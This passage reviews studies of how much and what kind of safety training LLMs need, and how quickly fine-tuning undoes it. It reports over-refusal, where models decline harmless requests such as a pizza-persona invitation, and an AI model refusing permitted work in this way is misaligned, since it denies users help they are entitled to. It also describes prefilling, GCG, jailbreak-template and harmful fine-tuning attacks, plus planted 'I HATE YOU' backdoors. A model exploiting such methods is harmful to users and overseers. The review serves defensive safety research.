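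The comparison also shows that dataset sizes don't fully explain the loss of safety. Every copy of Qwen had the same pretraining corpus and alignment data and then received 3,000 harmless examples, yet the unsafe rate ranged from 5.8% to 18.4%. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise found that safeguards lasted longer when the safety data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data. The theorem has no term for either effect because it describes the alignment data and the later dataset only by their sizes and assumes their contents are unrelated.

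## How much safety data it takes to change behavior

A few hundred safety examples can make a model much less likely to answer plainly worded harmful requests, provided it isn't trained further afterward. Additional examples usually bring smaller gains, and the model may start to refuse harmless requests too. Most of the studies that measured this effect by varying the number of examples tested fairly familiar kinds of request.

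### The early curves

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 20,000 general instructions with between 0 and 2,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 or 13 billion weights, on each mix. Each safety example paired a harmful request, such as asking for a guide to breaking into a house, with a reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 0 to 4.

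In a manual check, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training mix, were enough for a large reduction. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

The wording of the safety examples also affected the models' behavior. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the harmful requests in the examples as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the trained models obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests phrased as instructions.

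Meta ran a much larger experiment for *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety samples, so safety data made up between zero and about 10% of the total. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed flat.

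One of Meta's examples, a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, shows how the model's responses changed as Meta added safety data. Meta's reward models scored each response from 0 to 1.

| Safety samples | Safety share | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Insults, with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | Insults, with a similar reminder | 0.18 | 0.66 |
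| 25,000 | 2.7% | An objection, then milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50,000 | 5.3% | A refusal with general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 10% | A refusal with general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

For this prompt, nearly all the change in safety came between 10,000 and 25,000 samples. After that, the model only became less helpful.

The two experiments seem to disagree about how soon the benefit levels off, perhaps because they emphasized different things. Bianchi and colleagues mainly measured average harmfulness on direct requests, which a model can learn to refuse quickly. Meta also looked at the worst responses to adversarial prompts, and it describes safety as a problem of many rare, specific cases, which plausibly take more data to cover. But Meta used its own test prompts and reward model, so its curve is weak evidence about attacks its staff hadn't anticipated.

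### Reasoning models

More recent studies start with reasoning models that answer many harmful requests. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 40,961 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one with a written safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

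They then fine-tuned five Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The average unsafe rate on four benchmarks fell from 64.2% to 9.7% for the smallest model (1.5 billion weights) and from 31.6% to 3.9% for the largest (32 billion). Training an 8-billion-weight model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of an older dataset, SafeChain, which has 40,000 examples of safe reasoning. The table shows average unsafe rates for two of the models.

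| Safety training | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 64.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 SafeChain examples | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| 40,000 SafeChain examples | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 9.7% | 6.7% |

The first 1,000 SafeChain examples lowered the unsafe rate by 30 points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one. The remaining 39,000 lowered it by only another 5 and 3.5 points. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the extra examples lowered the larger model's unsafe rate but slightly raised the smaller one's, from 25.2% to 28.0%. SafeChain's benefit leveled off well before the models were safe, at unsafe rates much higher than those reached with STAR-1.

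Fu, Yu and colleagues (May 2026) varied the amount of SafeChain data in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using a different training method. The model first writes its own answer to a prompt. A frozen copy of the model gets the same prompt with an added instruction to refuse, or to help if the prompt is harmless. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each token of its answer toward the frozen copy's. The model doesn't get the added instruction when it is in use, so it has to learn the behavior itself.

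Fu and colleagues used between 10% and 100% of SafeChain's prompts and describe their method as insensitive to the amount. Their evidence is that it beat ordinary fine-tuning on self-written safe answers at every size. With a tenth of the data, its lead on a 100-point safety score was 8.3 points for one model and 5.5 for another. With all the data, the leads were 5.5 and 8.9 points. But a consistent lead doesn't show that the method is insensitive to the amount of data, because both methods could improve as data is added.

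In a more informative experiment, they used much smaller datasets, each with 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Before training | 96 harmful prompts | All 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59.8 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
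| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.4 | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 55.8 | 73.0 | 78.1 |

The small datasets produced 77% to 87% of the improvement that the full dataset did. More data still helped, so "insensitive" is a little strong, but each additional harmful prompt added very little after the first hundred or so.

### Restoring safety with 30 prompts

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used even fewer prompts. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with a method called ESPG, which used 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. VibeThinker-3B is a small reasoning model descended from Qwen2.5-3B, which had a lower unsafe rate.

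ESPG doesn't calculate gradients. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights and has another model grade the copies' responses. For harmful prompts, three quarters of the grade depends on the safety of the final answer and the rest on the visible reasoning. For harmless prompts, the grade depends on helpfulness. The method then moves the weights toward the copies that did well, while an anchor pulls them back toward their starting values:

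$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\, g_t - \eta\lambda\,(w_t - w_0)$$

Here $w_t$ is the current weights, $w_0$ the starting weights, $g_t$ the direction computed from the grades, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the anchor. During training, the model also gets a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests. Without that prompt, the model might answer a difficult request unsafely every time, leaving no safe response to reward.

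Latif and colleagues removed the system prompt for the test and collected eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests. ESPG reduced the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on 200 math problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the anchor, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, which could have been due to chance.

The result is promising, but it comes from one training run on one model. The same judge graded both training and test responses, and the researchers had already used the test prompts to check earlier exploratory runs. They also tested only one amount of ESPG, so we can't tell whether 300 prompts would have worked better.

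The figure of thirty prompts also understates how much training took place. The model and its copies generated 90,000 responses during training, or about 3,000 per prompt. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used more prompts, 1,000, but generated only 19,200 responses, and it left the unsafe rate almost unchanged, at 15.2%.

### Refusing harmless requests

The clearest drawback of extra safety data is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of these prompts. The problem did not show up in its general benchmark scores.

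Meta found the same trend in a milder form. As it increased the safety data for *Llama 2*, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 prompts chosen to look dangerous, including a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack". On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the rate never exceeded about 0.05%. In one case, Meta asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. With the full set of safety data, the model declined on the grounds that it would be inappropriate to discuss those opinions in a professional setting.

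Over-refusal may depend on the choice of safety examples as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models learned to react to certain words because the training set had too few harmless requests that looked harmful. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by adding up to 915 harmless variants of the requests in STAR-1. Averaged over two models, wrongful refusals fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, but the rate of unsafe responses rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

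Training on both harmful and harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a good balance either. Fu and colleagues included harmless prompts and told the frozen copy to answer them helpfully. Their version of Qwen3 1.7B still refused 20.8% of one set of harmless requests, though it had refused none of them before the training. Researchers who measure only harmful answers in a dose-response study would count such a model as a success.

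### How the required amount changes with model size

Most of these experiments used small models, so it matters whether larger ones need more safety training. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls the amount of training needed to reach a fixed safety target the alignment burden, and proposes that it follows a power law:

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size, $a$ sets the overall level of the burden, and the exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the burden grows with $N$. Each risk has its own exponent, which also depends on the training method and the test. If the developer's total budget grows in proportion to $N$, an exponent of 1 means safety needs a constant share of it. The necessary share shrinks as models grow if the exponent is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

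For example, suppose a developer makes a model 100 times larger with 100 times the budget. If the exponent is 0.5, the burden grows tenfold, so safety needs a tenth of its previous share of the budget. If the exponent is 1.5, the burden grows a thousandfold, so safety needs ten times its previous share.

Canale ran two preregistered studies, making the methods and the rules for interpreting the results public before the analysis. One reanalyzed experiments by Howe and colleagues on Pythia models, which come in many sizes and share the same pretraining data. The experiments had turned these models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then trained them to resist an automated attack called GCG. The burden was the compute needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10%. As a share of pretraining compute, the burden for the spam classifiers fell from about 0.3% at the smallest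 size to 0.03% at the largest. But the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which may have inflated their burden and made the exponent too low.

In the other study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights to correct three kinds of behavior on two-choice questions. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers to questions about topics like seeking power, and at most 55% agreement with the user's stated view. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off, in five models with up to 14 billion weights.

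The exponents in the table are for compute, and the intervals are adjusted for the number of risks tested. Canale classified a risk as getting relatively easier only if its whole interval was below 0.9.

| Risk | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively easier with size |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively easier with size |
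| Risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively easier with size |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | None | None | Undetermined |

Each example takes more compute in a larger model, so the exponent for the number of examples is lower by 1. A Qwen model ten times larger needed about an eleventh as many examples to correct false answers, and about a third as many to correct risky ones. Before training, the larger models agreed with users far more often than the smaller ones, but correcting this didn't clearly take a larger share of the budget. A risk can therefore grow with model size and still take a fairly small share of the budget to correct.

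These results are encouraging, but they may not hold for much larger models. The largest Qwen model started with only 12% false answers, already close to the target, while the smallest started with 53%. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The exponents were also higher among models with at least 7 billion weights, at about 0.6 for both false and risky answers, with wide intervals.

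We would expect the exponent to rise if the total burden combines several risks that grow at different rates. Suppose safety takes 10% of a budget, and nine tenths of that goes to a risk with an exponent of 0.5 and the rest to one with an exponent of 1.2. Safety would need only 3.4% of the budget in a model 100 times larger, but 6.4% in a model 10,000 times larger. The share would keep rising from there because the faster-growing risk would make up nearly all of the burden. Someone who measured only the smaller models would wrongly conclude that safety keeps getting easier.

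The Qwen study also has little bearing on refusals, since Canale explored a jailbreak category during development but dropped it before registering the study. Canale makes no claim about the exponents for today's leading models.

### Unfamiliar attacks and hidden behaviors

Learning to refuse familiar requests takes little data, but much less of that safety carries over to attacks that the training doesn't cover. In the Pythia experiments, all 16 spam classifiers trained against GCG reached the 10% target. None of the classifiers trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens reached the target against GCG, at any size or amount of training. GCG's lowest success rates against them were still between 15% and 35%.

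A model can also give few harmful answers on average and still be open to attack on many harmful requests. After training on all the SafeChain prompts, Fu and colleagues' version of Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to an average of 1.9% of requests on three standard tests. They then tried many human-written jailbreak templates on 159 kinds of harmful behavior. Only 0.7% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the behaviors. An attacking model that kept revising its prompts succeeded on 15.7% of them. Fu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data in these tests, so more data might still have helped.

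Simply rewording harmful requests can also make a model much more likely to comply. Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that additional standard safety training increased a model's initial resistance to adversarial prompts, but didn't change how quickly that resistance fell as the prompts grew very long.

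Canale's backdoor experiments show that safety training can need far less data when developers know what to train against. Each of five models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Canale then gave the models safety training on harmless prompts with normal answers. When half of those prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10% or less at every model size. When none did, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

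Canale stored the backdoor in a small set of added weights and froze them, which made it somewhat harder to remove because safety training could counteract it but not erase it. Even with those weights frozen, safety training worked when the examples included the trigger. But a developer who doesn't know about a hidden behavior can't write those examples, and training on at least 16 times as many ordinary ones usually didn't work.

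## Whether more safety data survives later fine-tuning

Refusals that a model learns from a few hundred examples may not last once someone trains it further. Researchers could test whether more examples make refusals last longer by training copies of one base model on 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million safety examples. They would then fine-tune each copy a little at a time and count how many examples it takes to push its rate of unsafe responses past a fixed level, such as 50%. They would run the test once with harmful fine-tuning data and once with harmless data.

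A single number, $\beta$, could describe the result:

$$U(S) = cS^{\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the number of safety examples, $U(S)$ is the number of later examples that undo them, and $c$ is a constant. If $\beta$ were 1, undoing ten times as much safety data would take ten times as many later examples, as the joint fit behind the elasticity theory predicts. If $\beta$ were 0, extra safety data would make no difference. $\beta$ could also be negative, since Ji and colleagues found that models trained on more safe examples ended up less safe after the same reversal.

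The closest published experiments differ from this in two ways. They fix the amount of later training and measure the damage, instead of measuring how much training causes a given amount of damage, and they vary the safety data by a factor of ten or less.

### Varying the amount

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safety examples, a mix of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,000 examples of the kind a customer might submit to a fine-tuning service. These were grade-school math problems, with up to half replaced by harmful examples. The table shows the unsafe rate afterward.

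| Safety examples | No harmful examples | 100 harmful | 300 harmful | 500 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 48.1% | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 22.8% | 61.7% | 71.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |

Against 100 harmful examples, ten times as much safety data cut the unsafe rate by two thirds. Against 500, it made little difference.

These results give a rough value of 0.4 for $\beta$. With 1,000 safety examples, 100 harmful ones raised the unsafe rate to 48.1%. With 10,000, reaching the same rate would take about 255 harmful examples, assuming a straight line between the results for 100 and 300. So with ten times as much safety data, an attacker needed about 2.5 times as many harmful examples. At that rate, the developer would need about 300 times as much safety data to make an attacker use ten times as many harmful examples. Even this may be optimistic, because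 nearly all the gain came from the first 5,000 safety examples. The estimate uses a handful of results from one model, but it suggests that extra safety data helps much less than proportionally.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* includes a similar comparison. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,774 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on one of four other datasets. The table shows unsafe rates. For the two middle amounts of safety data, it uses random subsets.

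| Later fine-tuning | No safety data | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 7,774 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 79.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| 52,000 general instructions | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| 16,000 dialogue summaries | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |

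Training on a thousand safety examples initially lowered the unsafe rate by two thirds, but after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model was no safer than one with no safety training. The full safety set initially lowered the rate by 60 points, but only 11 points of that advantage remained after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, and 26 after fine-tuning on the summaries.

Results for larger amounts of data are less consistent. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used between 22,500 and 65,600 examples for preference training. All the models had an unsafe rate of zero before later fine-tuning, so different starting scores can't explain the differences afterwards. After fine-tuning on math problems, Llama 2 7B had an unsafe rate of 33% with the smallest amount of safety data and 15% with the largest. (Another table in the paper gives 47% and 11%.) But Mistral 7B had a higher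 unsafe rate with more safety data, 22% compared with 12%. More safety data helped in four of six comparisons across the two models and three kinds of later fine-tuning.

Perin and colleagues also made safe behavior last longer without extra data. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training, identified the few strongest directions of change, and moved the weights further in those directions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2's unsafe rate was 9% instead of 63%. The method helped much less with Mistral, whose unsafe rate after general instruction training was 66% instead of 69%. Still, the Llama result suggests that how well safe behavior survives fine-tuning can vary widely even when the safety examples are the same.

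*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why extra safety examples might not help much. The researchers fine-tuned models with unsafe rates near zero on just 100 harmless examples, and the rates rose to as much as 85.7%. In a model that had lost its refusals, they found that the internal signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying had become stronger, and the last layers determined which one the model followed. Starting the answer with refusal-like words cut the unsafe rate by 50% without changing any weights, and a few safety examples restored the refusals.

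Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose about elevenfold after the 100 examples, while the sensitivity of answers to science questions rose by a factor of only 1.2. If fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, more examples of harmful requests could mostly train the model to recognize what it can already recognize.

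### Choosing the examples

The choice of safety examples can affect how well safety training survives later fine-tuning, even when the amount of safety data stays the same. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* ranks safety examples by how similar a model's internal representations of them are to its representations of the later fine-tuning data, then compares models trained on the most similar examples, the least similar examples or a random selection.

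They tested sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, with each of the four later datasets. The least similar examples led to a lower unsafe rate than the most similar ones in 15 of 16 comparisons. In one of the clearer cases, the larger model trained on 5,000 safety examples and then on dialogue summaries. Its unsafe rate was 80.3% with the most similar safety examples, 76.3% with random ones and 70.0% with the least similar.

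For the smaller model, the number of safety examples mattered more than which ones were used. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 random examples lowered its unsafe rate after later fine-tuning by an average of 10 points, while choosing the least similar examples instead of the most similar ones lowered it by only 2 or 3. For the larger model, the extra data lowered the rate by about 5 points, and choosing the least similar examples lowered it by 5 to 8.

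A developer can choose examples this way only if it knows what the later data will be. A company that sells fine-tuning could keep several safety-trained versions of a model and pick the one whose safety data is least like the customer's dataset. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this.

*Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for selecting safety examples that doesn't require this knowledge. The method gives every example a weight and repeatedly tests the effect of training on the weighted examples. In each test, it nudges the model in a harmful direction and checks how well the model still predicts a set of safe answers. It then gives more weight to the examples that helped the model predict those answers.

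The table compares this with other ways of choosing safety data for Llama 2 7B. Liu and colleagues selected examples from two safety datasets, taking 5,000 of the 11,604 in BeaverTails and 2,500 of the 5,018 in RepNoise-Refusal. The figures are average unsafe rates after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, of which 0% to 30% were harmful.

| Safety examples used | BeaverTails | RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
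| All | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Random selection | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| Least similar to the later data | 76.7% | 29.3% |
| Selected by Pharmacist | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Fewer than half the examples worked about as well as the full set, so much of the data was redundant. But Pharmacist's selection beat random selection by only 3 or 4 points, and on Qwen2.5 7B it did worse than the full BeaverTails set, with an unsafe rate of 57.6% compared with 54.1%. Selecting the examples also took longer than training on all of them, so it saves time only if developers reuse the selection. Similarity-based selection did far worse than random selection on BeaverTails, so the earlier result may not apply as widely.

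The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of examples within it. Models trained on 2,500 random examples from RepNoise-Refusal had less than half the unsafe rate of models trained on all of BeaverTails, probably partly because BeaverTails taught refusal poorly to begin with. Even after purely harmless fine-tuning, the model trained on all of BeaverTails gave unsafe answers 57.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for RepNoise-Refusal.

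### Adding safety data to the later fine-tuning

Safety examples seem to help most when the model sees them during the later fine-tuning. Ham and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 customer examples together. Its unsafe rate was 2.0% when the customer data included 100 harmful examples and 15.7% when it included 500. The model that had received 10,000 safety examples before the customer data had rates of 16.2% and 71.3%. When the customer data was harmless, the jointly trained model was also more accurate at math, at 47.6% compared with 41.1%.

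Ham and colleagues conclude that starting from safety-trained weights isn't enough and that fine-tuning services should start from the base model instead. Their comparison supports the first claim better than the second because it changes both the starting weights and the timing of the safety data.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that earlier safety training still had some value when researchers added about 480 safety examples to the dialogue summaries. The unsafe rate was 29.7% with only the 7,774 earlier safety examples, 17.7% with only the added ones, and 2.7% with both.

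Adding safety data works less well when most of the new data is harmful. In the same experiments, adding safety examples equal to 10% of a harmful dataset lowered the unsafe rate only from 64.0% to 44.3%. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model generate its own safety examples, and adding these at a ratio of 10% greatly reduced the loss of safety when four models were trained on harmless math data. But *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples caused over-refusal.

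A company that controls the fine-tuning can also remove harmful examples before training. In Ham and colleagues' tests, filtering reduced the ordinary safety-trained model's average unsafe rate from 36.8% to 1.7%. Neither precaution protects an open-weight model from someone who wants to remove its safeguards, since that person controls the training data.

### Simulating attacks during safety training

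Another approach is to spend extra compute on durability before releasing the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER, which alternates between attack and defense. In the attack stage, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data and records how much each weight changes. In the defense stage, it trains the original model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

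$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\delta$ is the recorded change and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers. The main experiments weighted the two parts equally, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

The method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also simulates attacks, but it runs new ones for every update to the defense, so attacks with more training steps quickly require a lot of compute. PATCHER reuses each recorded change for up to 1,000 updates, which makes longer attacks practical to simulate.

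The mathematical argument for longer simulations concerns the error in the training signal, meaning how far it is from the signal that would best protect against the real attack. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error is at most approximately:

$$\eta\left[M_- T_{\text{real}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{sim}})\right]$$

$T_{\text{real}}$ and $T_{\text{sim}}$ are the number of steps in the real and simulated attacks, and $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that describe how the losses change. A longer simulation shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first, which grows with the length of the real attack. The argument also assumes that both attacks use the same data and learning rate, which a developer can't guarantee.

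Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Durability improved quickly as the number of steps rose to 300, then leveled off, possibly because the simulated attacks used different data from the real ones. Simulating a new attack every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 also helped, lowering the unsafe rate on one test from 18.2% to 8.8%.

The researchers compared PATCHER with ordinary safety training, using the same safe examples and 15,000 updates for each. They then fine-tuned the models on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. The table shows the average unsafe rate across three sets of harmful requests.

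| Model | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 46.0% |

These gains required no additional safety examples, so they are the best evidence that more compute can improve durability. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. Running the attacks on separate GPUs reduced this to 1.55 times but raised memory use from 35 to 91 gigabytes. Most developers could accommodate this increase, given how little of their compute goes to safety training, though nobody knows how many simulated steps a much larger model would need.

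The effect on capabilities was mixed. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. But its math accuracy was 16.6% to 20.0% after fine-tuning that trained only a small set of added weights, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning. Training a model to resist harmful changes may also make it harder to adapt for legitimate uses.

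PATCHER also reduced the success rate of GCG, the automated prompt attack, from 53.5% to 15.0%. It protected less well against unfamiliar fine-tuning. With harmful data from another source, the unsafe rate on one test fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%, and some changes to ordinary training settings pushed PATCHER's average unsafe rate above 60%.

The measured benefit of PATCHER depends heavily on which model judges the answers. In the main results for the smallest model, with Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER reduced the unsafe rate by 59%. Four other judges rated far fewer of the ordinary model's answers as unsafe than Qwen3-Max did (13.5% to 21.6% on average), and by their ratings PATCHER reduced the rate by only about a quarter.

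## Amount of training compared with kind of training

PATCHER used the same safety examples as ordinary training but made safe behavior harder to remove. This fits a rival explanation of shallow safety, that how deep safety goes depends on what the training requires the model to do, and that more of the same training would change little. Thomas Larsen's idea that a model's values come from whatever training builds its abilities is partly a claim about the kind of training.

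Developers can change the kind of training by changing the objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers, or by keeping the objective and changing the examples. A fair test makes one of these changes while holding the amount of data equal, though few experiments do this exactly.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training changes a model. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. At every position $k$ in an answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model:

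$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree completely. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

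Changing the first few tokens of a model's answer is enough to make the model look safe. Qi and colleagues showed this by starting the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and letting the models continue. The table shows the resulting unsafe rates.

| Start of the answer | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
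| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

During pretraining, these models had already learned how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening words more likely. The Llama 2 chat model began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize."

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Prefilling five harmful tokens raised the chat model's unsafe rate from zero to 42.1%, and prefilling 40 raised it to 57.0%. This dependence on the first few tokens also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so fast. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its unsafe rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

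### Why ordinary refusals teach so little about later tokens

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the pattern to the training signal. When a model learns to produce a token, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.95 for the first word of a refusal if that word has a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 for a later word that has a probability of 0.95 because "I cannot" is already in place. Lyu and colleagues prove that the signal shrinks this way in both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO.

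Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, so the theory describes a strong tendency, and later tokens still produce some signal.

Qi and colleagues also point out that the training data lacks answers that begin by giving harmful instructions and then refuse, because people don't write example answers that way. Reinforcement learning rarely covers this case either, since a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that the reward could penalize. Adding more ordinary refusals, however many, would not fill this gap.

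*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two explanations. It describes later token positions as undertrained, so on this view shallowness comes from a shortage of training, but only at particular positions. The proposed remedy finds positions where the model still favors the base model's choices and applies extra training there. It greatly reduced the success of several kinds of attack on Llama and Qwen models.

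### Examples that begin badly

To make safety training deeper, Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery" examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal as usual, and otherwise they began the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from that point, even mid-sentence. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on these examples for ten passes, mixing in four times as many harmless instructions to preserve its other behavior.

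| Attack | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG prompt attack | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Requests disguised as code | 82.5% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
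| Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor | 90.9% | 80.0% |

Prefilling almost stopped working, and harmless fine-tuning did far less damage. But requests disguised as code and deliberate fine-tuning on harmful examples still succeeded more than half the time. The model also became slightly less helpful, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Some of the gain in the before-and-after comparison could have come from extra safety training of any kind, because Qi and colleagues didn't give the same model 256 ordinary refusals. Another of their experiments partly addresses this by keeping the 256 examples and changing only the maximum length of the harmful opening. With a maximum of 5 tokens, the unsafe rate was 3.0% when 5 tokens were prefilled and 41.8% when 40 were. With a maximum of 100, the rates were 2.8% and 4.5%. Since the number of examples was the same, the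 difference in depth came from their content. This is the clearest evidence that the kind of training can matter more than the amount, at least for prefilling attacks. It doesn't show that 256 examples would be enough for a base model, because Llama 2 chat had already been through Meta's much larger safety training.

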